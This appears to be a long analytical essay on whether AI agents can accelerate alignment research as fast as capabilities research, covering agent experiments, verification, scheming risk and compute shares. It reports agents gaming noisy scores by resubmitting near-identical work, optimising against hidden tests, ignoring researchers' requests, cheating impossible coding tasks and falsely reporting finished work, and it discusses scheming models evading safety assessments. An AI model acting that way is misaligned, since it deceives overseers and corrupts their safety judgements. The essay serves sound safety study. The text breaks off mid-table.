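Both Anthropic teams released their code, so other groups can check the work. The closest independent evidence comes from Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team built its own system for running groups of research agents. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of its runs, in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results.

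In one run, agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it incoherent. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then paused copies of the agents partway through and asked them what they were doing. One had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had given up on the public measure and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance.

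In another run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The scoring was far too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. They then invented harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The team calls this by far its most successful run, and the agents did much the same thing when it repeated the run. It thinks that having no score left to chase freed the agents to do what the researchers wanted. However, by then the agents' descriptions of their work had become so dense that people had trouble telling what they were doing.

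The last run had no good measure. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After around 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it scored well. The researchers asked for better science, but the agents went back to pursuing higher scores. The same thing happened in a second run with a different Claude model. The task specified which conclusion the agents should reach, and Arcadia's team suspects that this may have encouraged them to cut corners.

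Resubmitting work in the hope of a lucky score was the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August experiment, though it was rare there. It took over Arcadia's blog-post run completely. One reader described the same behaviour in a hobby project, in which Claude had 20 chances to submit a program for redrawing images with polygons. The reader had told Claude that only a hidden final test counted, but its last 13 submissions were the same program with different random seeds. This seems to happen less with better measures, but even a decent measure doesn't prevent it.

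Arcadia built its automated research system partly to speed up its own alignment work. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system wasn't valuable for that, though it was useful for collecting examples of how automated research goes wrong. This is limited evidence on whether such agents make alignment researchers faster, since it comes from one small team, and Anthropic has more computing power and knows its own models better. But the team had reason to want the system to work, and its judgement covers the whole job of doing research, which the scores in Anthropic's experiments don't.

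### From these results to equal speedups

Neither Anthropic experiment measured the ratio $r/c$, because neither had a matching group of agents working on capabilities. But the experiments do show that repair can take the same form as capabilities research. Once a failure has a good automatic score, an agent can fix it the same way it would improve results on a programming benchmark, and almost nothing in the August loop is specific to alignment. It would be surprising if agents were much slower at this kind of repair than at capabilities research, which supports the symmetry argument.

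The loop covers only part of a repair. In the earlier example of a ten-week repair with five equal stages, these agents did most of the work of proposing a fix and the automatic part of validating it. If those two stages went ten times faster and the others stayed the same, the repair would take 6.4 weeks, a speedup of about 1.6. Even if the two stages took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.7. Other tools may speed up the remaining stages, but these experiments didn't measure by how much.

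People had also noticed each failure, argued about what counted as an example, and written the benchmarks in advance. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand to check that the marking was correct and that the questions drew out the failure. Having several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents worked against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three teams that each worked against a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no difference, on average, to results on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

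The agents' speed depends on having good tests, which they may not be able to produce themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with the idea. It also introduced a test of how well agents can locate hacks, and current agents don't yet do this well enough. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August agents would have had no way to measure their progress on a failure that has no benchmark yet.

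A rising score can also stop meaning a safer model. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and audited each with Petri, where a lower number is safer:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
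| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety came in the bottom half of the leaderboard. On deception, the difference in safety between the winner and a middling method could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the small models may have been about as safe as they could get, but they audited too few methods to tell which is right. If the pattern holds, much of what the agents did later in a run raised the score without making the model safer. A speedup based on the score would then overstate how much faster repair became.

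The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about half an hour to train and could be scored quickly. Chen and colleagues worry that more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and that confirming them may take many such runs. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

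Slow tests could greatly reduce the speedup. Suppose a person takes 24 hours to devise and code an idea, and an agent takes one. If testing the idea takes another hour, an attempt takes the person 25 hours and the agent two, so the agent is 12.5 times faster. If the test takes three days, the person needs 96 hours and the agent 73, so the agent is only about 1.3 times faster. Running many tests in parallel would help, as long as the ideas don't depend on one another's results. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which ideas will work, or finding quick measurements that reliably predict the results of slow ones. Either method would first require running enough slow tests to show that its predictions were right.

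## Whether a fix can be checked when no benchmark measures it

Anthropic's agents could repair ten known failures because people had already written a benchmark for each one. Many questions about a model's safety have no benchmark, such as whether a model that behaves well in every test would still behave well if it thought nobody could stop it. If agents help only where a benchmark exists, the symmetry argument covers only part of alignment repair, and perhaps not the most important part. But scientists in most fields check one another's work without benchmarks, so it may be possible to check alignment fixes without them too.

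### Work that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith takes a middle position that relies on this fact about science. He sorts research into three kinds by how people can check it: work that raises a number, normal science, and conceptual research.

Researchers in a normal science such as biology judge work by whether the experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts, and rarely by whether a score went up. Carlsmith thinks scientists have a fairly strong record of making these judgments, because they can keep testing ideas against the world and check the mathematics. Fields without these advantages do worse. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

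Conceptual research has neither advantage, at least when someone has to judge it. The label depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with mathematics and observation.

Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid its reward hacking without removing it. No benchmark could have shown how to interpret this result, but anyone who doubted the researchers' explanation could repeat the experiment, vary it or try it on another model. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are better placed than most scientists, because they can study both a model's behaviour and its internal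 activity, and their experiments run at the speed of a computer.

A commenter on the essay thought this made normal science sound too easy. The commenter had found two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, one about ten times the other. Repeating both experiments would probably confirm both figures, because one team had likely measured something slightly different from what it thought. Somebody has to think of that explanation, and more data won't necessarily help them do so. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to have the same flaw. Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that an experiment can test the explanation once somebody proposes it.

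Capabilities researchers need the same skill, which matters for the ratio $r/c$. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. If a company asks an AI for a plan to build more general AI, and the plan flatters the company's existing beliefs but fails, the company loses time and money. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate this kind of work, and alignment researchers can use the same methods.

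He finds this only partly reassuring, and one reason is timing. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion may automate AI research first and leave biology for later. Methods for judging less measurable work might then arrive with little time left to use them. They might also arrive only with much more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme.

### Using the checkable part to reach the rest

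Conceptual alignment research includes defining agency precisely, working out how a new kind of failure might happen, and criticising plans for systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using a great deal of that automated labour to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

He doesn't think this is circular. A company might build an AI that does conceptual research without first making many conceptual advances itself, just as it could build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics. He is "cautiously optimistic" that no major conceptual advance has to come first, though he doesn't rule out needing one.

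The plan works because people can test a *method of judging* research on questions whose answers they already know. Carlsmith describes an experiment with string theory, a difficult branch of theoretical physics:

1. Researchers hold some recent string theory results out of an AI's training data.
2. They recruit physicists who don't know string theory and couldn't evaluate such work unaided.
3. The physicists use the AI to try to reach the results, with help from a scalable oversight method. In debate, for instance, one AI argues for the true answer and another for a false one.
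4. The researchers compare what the physicists concluded with the results they held back.

A method that often leads the physicists to the right answer deserves some trust. This experiment also produces a score, so agents could try many variations of the method, much as Anthropic's agents did with training methods.

Some tests come closer to conceptual research. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people spot mistakes they had missed. An AI trained only on data from before a certain date could forecast events that have since happened. Carlsmith also suggests asking an AI to predict the future of a small simulated civilisation, then running the simulation to check the prediction.

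These experiments could improve people's judgement a good deal, but they all use questions with known answers. Someone would still have to decide whether a method that worked for string theory will also work for a question about superhuman AI that nobody can answer yet. Carlsmith accepts that nobody knows how far such methods will go. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI debates. But he only needs a way to judge work at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging superhuman work.

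At the end of the plan, people must combine all the empirical evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. Carlsmith says this is at least partly a conceptual task, even for the first automated researchers.

### What the evidence has to add up to

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute focus on that last task in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the one before. People and the current agent study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, and it helps to assess its successor.

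This process could go wrong because the current agent is scheming, or because nobody finds a way to align the next one. In the second case, people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and focus on a third, in which every agent does roughly what it was asked to do and the assessment looks convincing but is wrong.

Their argument starts from the fact that a developer can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests, models deliberately built with known faults, and detectors trained to read a model's internal activity. They then have to decide what the results imply about the model they care about.

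Suppose researchers train a small model to lie about one subject and build a detector that catches it nearly every time. They then run the detector on a much larger new model, and it finds nothing. The new model may be honest, or it may lie in a way the detector can't recognise. Running the detector again won't show which, because its reliability on the new model depends on how much a small model trained to lie resembles a large one that wasn't.

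Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criterion of success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because exact rules for it would be difficult to write, but people do it well and can easily correct an AI's mistakes. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgement about it is systematically flawed. Collecting more human ratings then teaches an AI the same flaw.

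People at AI companies currently do most of this judging, choosing what to measure and deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Agents do the more clearly defined work, though even that involves some judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make each scenario and how to read an ambiguous answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents later to choose research directions, invent new measures and write the assessments, while people review the results, much as a funding body does for a grant.

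Agents that invent their own measures are a particular concern. People devised the score that Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents tried to raise. If an agent had devised it and made a subtle mistake, every method later optimised for that score would have inherited the mistake.

### Ten results that agree

An assessment can be badly wrong even if each of its studies is sound, because the studies may share a weakness.

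A developer starts out thinking it equally likely that its new model is scheming or not. Its agents carry out ten studies, and all ten come out reassuring. If the model isn't scheming, every study was certain to come out that way. If it is scheming, each study had a one-in-three chance of coming out reassuring anyway. When the studies are independent, the chance that a scheming model would pass all ten is

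$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{59{,}049}$$

The developer started at even odds, so the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Most people would be happy to release a model on that evidence.

Now suppose all ten studies assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If the theory is false, the studies come out reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The developer is fairly confident in the theory and gives it only a 10% chance of being false. A scheming model would then pass all ten studies with probability

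$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.1$$

and the probability that the model is scheming is

$$\frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

That is about 1 in 11, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure, although the results are exactly the same. Adding more studies of the same kind barely helps:

| Reassuring studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that the shared theory is false |
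|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

The second five studies reduce the risk only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Varying the assumptions would have reduced it much more. If five studies depended on one theory and five on an unrelated theory, and each theory had a 10% chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.1%.

The 10% is the developer's guess, and the estimated risk depends almost entirely on it. A guess of 2% would give a risk of about 2%, and a guess of 30% would give about 23%. None of the ten studies provides this number, so somebody has to judge how likely the theory is to be wrong. The developer must also notice that the studies share a theory.

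This matters for speedups because automated research mostly provides more studies. A team of agents that produces a hundred studies in the time people take to produce ten appears to make safety research ten times faster. In this example, though, it would barely lower the risk unless some of the extra studies tested the theory itself.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, studies A and B might each be equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of each other, while study C is right if A and B are both right or both wrong, and wrong otherwise. Comparing the studies two at a time would show no connection, but knowing whether any two are right tells you whether the third is. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that relied on models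 being unable to do this would fail at once.

Engineers who assess dangerous equipment have some tools for combining evidence, including diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these diagrams only help with dependencies that somebody has noticed. An agent could also choose a few of the most important studies, which would be easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

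### Why an agent's mistakes are harder to find

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. To show that automation helps repair less than it helps capabilities research, a critic has to explain why these problems would be worse with agents. Bowkis and colleagues offer five reasons.

The most convincing reason to doubt human review is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on people's approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose that 100 pieces of research contain ten obvious mistakes and ten subtle ones. Reviewers catch all the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones, and miss nine. After developers train the agent on this feedback, its next 100 pieces contain one obvious mistake and ten subtle ones, so reviewers find two and miss nine. Known mistakes have fallen from 11 to two and the agent looks far more reliable, but just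 as many mistakes get through. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers won't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. That mistake is easy to spot once somebody mentions it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues in its style, and a human reviewer would probably never check a test for such clues.

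Copies of one model are also more likely than human researchers to share a blind spot. Two researchers may have read the same papers, but a hundred agents with identical weights learned everything they know from the same training run. They may also share biases from the reward signals used to train them. In the worked example, this would raise the chance that every study relies on the same false theory.

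Checking also gets harder as the number of studies grows, because any two might depend on each other. Ten studies form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form nearly half a million. Human reviewers can't examine every pair, and under pressure to keep up they may catch fewer mistakes in each study.

Finally, the solution to aligning a superhuman AI may depend on concepts or patterns that people can't follow. Reviewers then couldn't confirm the argument for the solution or find any flaw in it. This is the most speculative of the five reasons and applies mainly to a later stage, but better reviewers wouldn't solve the problem.

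Bowkis and colleagues give evidence that models already misreport their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. These failures are fairly easy to catch because people knew that the tasks were impossible. They don't show how often an agent's alignment research contains errors that experts miss. Nobody has a good estimate of that, partly because it would require finding the errors.

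Some of these effects could also work in the other direction. A developer can ask an agent to repeat an experiment 50 times with different assumptions, which no human colleague would tolerate, and can use agents from several companies to reduce shared blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for work where reviewers' approval is the only training signal, and weaker for experiments that other people can rerun.

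### Trying again

Science has survived a lot of bad judgement because later experiments can correct early mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light. They eventually gave it up after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905.

This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to confirm confidently. Bowkis and colleagues think it may fail altogether for an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is too optimistic, the developer releases a misaligned model, and only the resulting catastrophe exposes the mistake. They conclude that agents need to do such assessments reliably the first time.

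Christiano, the main source of the symmetry argument, agrees with part of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he notes that people usually resolve disagreements about method very slowly, by having failures "thrown in our face". Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the world may not force them to correct their mistakes in time. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

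But he thinks people can learn from failure before the one attempt that has to work. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, try to repair them and study the results, as they would in any other technical field. In his view, the lack of automatic correction makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but only moderately harder for science. This distinction seems right, since the same agents that could help a careful company find its own errors could help a hurried one produce a longer and more impressive safety case.

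### Whether checking is easier than producing

The symmetry argument depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it. Christiano is confident that they can, because he thinks that in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than doing it. The discussion under his post gives examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with. Physicists found it far easier to confirm general relativity than to invent it, and people can run programs on a new computer chip without knowing how to build one.

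John Wentworth thinks this one disagreement explains most of the difference between his views on AI and Christiano's (*My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, 2024). He expects that if he researched his keyboard, desk, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed. A chair may feel fine in the shop and hurt his neck after a month. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such problems.

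Wentworth expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. He thinks the results will satisfy every property that people know how to check, but will be bad in some important way that they don't think to check. In a reply to commenters, he adds that this only has to be true of one property, if people need that property to survive and can't verify it.

Commenters objected that Christiano claims only that checking is *easier than producing*, while Wentworth seems to argue against the stronger claim that checking is easy. Finding out whether a chair is comfortable is still far easier than making one, and a buyer who can't detect every flaw is better off with the chair than without it.

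The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether AI speeds up alignment research depends on how hard it is to check the work compared with doing it. If reviewing a good idea takes a tenth of the effort of finding it, AI helps a lot, even if reviewers miss some flaws. But judging whether a model is safe to release depends on how reliable the checking is, however little effort it takes. A company could therefore greatly speed up its alignment research and still be unable to trust its final safety assessment.

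#### Finding what isn't there

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay, who often wants to know whether a paper or analysis leaves out a key idea, made a more specific objection. If an AI names a missing idea, a person can usually check that it matters, but if the AI says nothing is missing, the person has nothing to check, and models sometimes approve work with a serious gap.

Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers have the same difficulty. They can ask an AI for a better model design and test its proposal, but they can't tell whether it missed a better one. He was looking for reasons to think alignment would be harder than other fields, and general doubts about training AI don't provide one.

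His reply is fair about training, but the two omissions have different consequences. The company still has a working model if an AI overlooks a better design, whereas the estimate of risk is wrong if the AI overlooks a way the model could deceive its users.

#### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, checking is easier than producing by as wide a margin as Christiano's argument could need. Mathematicians can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against a small set of logical rules. Finding the proof may take years, but the program will accept or reject it without any human judgement, however long it is and whoever wrote it. A scheming AI couldn't get a false step past a correctly working checker.

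Human readers are less dependable than proof assistants. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step.

Agents get almost perfect feedback in mathematics, and some alignment repair could benefit from this. A team might prove that a monitoring program never crashes, or that the software confining an agent never lets it write to certain files. If agents can find such proofs quickly, that part of repair could easily speed up as much as capabilities research.

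The difficulty is stating what to prove. One commenter under Wentworth's post imagined an AI that proves a particular refrigerator is the best one for its owner's long-term values. A computer could confirm every step, but the owner would also have to know whether the proof describes those values correctly. To prove that a model never deceives anyone, researchers would need a formal definition of deception and a description of the model's situation. They would also need good reasons to think that both match reality, which brings back fuzzy questions. Software engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale, since specifying exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it.

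### Training agents on tasks that people can't mark

If human approval is a poor guide to some kinds of research, developers need another way to train agents to do that research. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two candidates.

One approach is to train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. It is hard to grade an experiment designed to reveal whether a model is honest, but easy to grade predictions of the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that became very good at these predictions might have learned a lot about what makes models honest, but only from the tests people already have. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have become good at predicting the results of bad tests.

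Carlsmith suggests studying how well skills carry over in cases where people can still check the results. Researchers could train an AI on physics problems of difficulty one, test it on difficulty two, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on difficulty three, where they can't check its answers. This is reasonable evidence if nothing important changes between the levels, but weak evidence if the AI is deliberately misleading them.

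The other candidate is scalable oversight, which often involves splitting a difficult question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, such as how much one experiment on an artificially faulty model reveals about a real one. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

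The other obstacle is combining the answers. In a debate about a logical argument, the judge can concentrate on one disputed step, because a single false step invalidates the argument. A safety assessment is instead made up of probabilities, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they depend on one another, as the example of the ten studies showed. Existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to do this.

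Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments much like Carlsmith's. Researchers could ask people to judge work in unfamiliar fields with AI help, then have specialists grade those judgments. They could take a research project that ended after an agent's training data did and see whether the agent reaches the same conclusions. A third proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score those studies by how well a different agent can predict the original findings from them. People would then have far less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

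Carlsmith largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about what to work on, but they disagree about how confident a developer should be before the work succeeds. Carlsmith thinks that automating empirical research first gives people "a real shot". Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do a growing share of that research, but they warn that a large amount of it could persuade a developer too early.

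### Evidence about the researcher

People judge research by more than its content. Carlsmith compares this to a detective hearing a detailed, consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because of the details and partly because few people could invent such a good story on the spot. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

Scientists rely on this kind of evidence all the time. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, so they can safely skim some of that colleague's work. They know much less about what an AI agent is trying to do, so they have to check its work more closely. If an agent were scheming, it might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and people would need much stricter checks. Carlsmith thinks anyone who used such an agent at all should do so only temporarily, and mainly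 for work that people can test thoroughly.

The most convenient evidence about an agent's aims is the reasoning it writes down while it works. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues observed that misalignment in current models was still often easy to catch, because models often wrote out what they intended to do. Anthropic also relied on written reasoning when it judged that it had caught most of its agents' cheating in August.

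A developer could spoil this evidence by accident. In the experiment Carlsmith cites, training a model not to reveal bad intentions hid the reward hacking without stopping it. A developer that can't check conceptual research directly has to rely more on knowing how the agent arrived at it, which is a good reason not to penalise agents for what they write in their reasoning.

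## Who gets the compute, and who needs it

Checking research takes computing power (compute) as well as human judgement. Arguments about compute often confuse how much each kind of research needs with how much it gets. If alignment repair needs little compute, cheap AI labour should speed it up more than capabilities research. But a company may give repair so little compute that it still falls behind capabilities.

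### What each kind of research waits for

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress much as Cotra does, but gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Tadepalli borrows the formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{pace of progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the compute available for research. With ten times as much labour and the same compute, progress is about 3.5 times faster.

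Suppose alignment research depends less on compute, with exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute. Ten times the labour then makes alignment research 6.3 times faster, and the ratio $r/c$ is about 1.8. The 0.2 is invented, but the same reasoning underlies Wehner's compute scores and the hope that alignment research will advance quickly while capabilities research is held up by large training runs.

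The hope assumes that capabilities researchers won't get more compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research, but Tadepalli thinks the share falls below half after allowing for the extra compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

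In the example, capabilities research goes 6.6 times faster if it gets ten times the labour and four times the compute. Alignment research goes 6.3 times faster with ten times the labour and no extra compute, so it no longer has an advantage, even though it needs compute much less.

Alignment repair may also come to need more compute. The half-hour tests in Anthropic's August experiment were possible because the models were small and the failures showed up in short answers. If a failure appeared only when a strong model worked alone for a day, and then only once in a thousand runs, confirming a fix would take about 3,000 clean runs by the rule of thumb for rare failures, or 72,000 hours of model time. At $4 an hour, roughly what those agents cost in model use, one fix would cost $288,000 to confirm. Testing 150 candidate fixes this way would cost about $43 million. In practice researchers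 would screen out most candidates with cheaper tests, but they would still need the expensive test at the end, and they would have to train the fix into a large model first.

Alignment repair probably gains more from labour than from compute today, but this could change as failures get harder to see. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario of full self-improvement, in which only compute limits the pace of progress. Labour would then be plentiful for both alignment and capability research, and their relative speed would depend largely on how companies divided their chips. Anthropic says it is least certain about whether people could solve alignment in that scenario.

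### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment when it announced its Superalignment team and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that it never got close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including its experiments on a weak model supervising a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more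 ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Alignment researchers were short of compute in at least this case, though the field as a whole may have been short of something else.

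OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the 20% could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI also said in 2024 that it had promised the compute to AI safety, which is broader than one team.

The phrase "secured to date" also mattered, because it fixed the amount while OpenAI's total kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the pledge covered a fifth of the 2023 capacity, it came to about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The share would be larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its promise while devoting a small and shrinking share of its compute to alignment.

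### What developers disclose now

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The estimate excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole effort. These qualifications are fair, but the figure covers only one week and comes from the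 company itself.

Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, which two outlets explain differently. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not show how much went to safety. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic's agents use twice as large a share of their compute on safety as the company does overall, which would mildly support the symmetry argument.

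The 6% is also a share of research compute, whereas OpenAI's pledge was a share of all the compute it had secured. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to its IPO filing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total would be roughly 4%.

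No comparable safety figure seems to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, but gives no separate figure for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. The system monitors OpenAI's riskiest work for problems, which is useful, but it isn't research into fixing them.

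Staff numbers are no more encouraging. Olson (2026) estimates very roughly in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### What a share buys

Automated research turns compute into labour, so even a small share of compute can support a large workforce. OpenAI's November study found that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In Anthropic's $18,000 weak-to-strong experiment, an agent-hour cost about $22, including the compute for the agent's experiments. At that rate, $2,400 would pay for about 109 agent-hours a day, enough for four or five agents working day and night.

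The work costs OpenAI less than list prices. But when customers want more than a company can supply, list prices are a reasonable measure of what it gives up, because a chip that runs a researcher's agents can't also serve a paying user. OpenAI hasn't published a separate figure for its safety researchers, so it isn't clear whether they use as much AI as their colleagues.

The same rate gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's 6% could buy. If research took two thirds of its bill for the first half of the year, 6% of that is about $2 million a day. At $22 an hour, that would keep about 3,700 agents running around the clock. Anthropic could probably use fewer than that productively, since the $22 covers experiments on very small models. A safety team with this budget could run thousands of agents or do large experiments, but it couldn't do much of both.

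### Whether a constant share is enough

In a forum post, the author asks whether companies would actually use human-level AI for alignment, as some of their safety plans assume. The companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to alignment. The author asks why, if it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it doesn't make sense to put most of the human researchers on it now.

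The author expects companies to use AI researchers as they use people, with nearly all of them on capabilities. A rival will probably be only a few months behind the first company to have AI researchers, so the leader will say it can't risk moving them to alignment. The author considers the reply that today's models are far from dangerous and that companies will change course when the danger is close, but would find this more convincing if the companies were already behaving cautiously.

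One commenter doubted that the plan needs companies to change course. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce becomes more powerful as the problem gets harder, which might be enough to keep pace. The commenter added that this depends on how difficult alignment is compared with capabilities, and that more resources would make success more likely.

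The arithmetic behind this reply is simple. Let $K$ now be a company's total compute, $\sigma$ the share that goes to safety and $\kappa$ the share that goes to capabilities. If progress on each side is proportional to its compute, then

$$\frac{dA}{dC} \propto \frac{\sigma K}{\kappa K} = \frac{\sigma}{\kappa}$$

A company that quadruples its compute but keeps the shares for safety and capabilities the same makes as much alignment progress per unit of capability progress as before, because total compute cancels out of the ratio. If the safety share falls from 5% to 1%, safety effort relative to capabilities effort falls fivefold, or slightly more if the freed compute goes to capabilities.

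Progress probably isn't proportional to compute, though. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of capabilities research grows with the square root of its compute. If safety research also follows a square root, changes in its share matter less:

| Safety share | Safety output if proportional to compute | Safety output if it follows a square root |
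|---|---|---|
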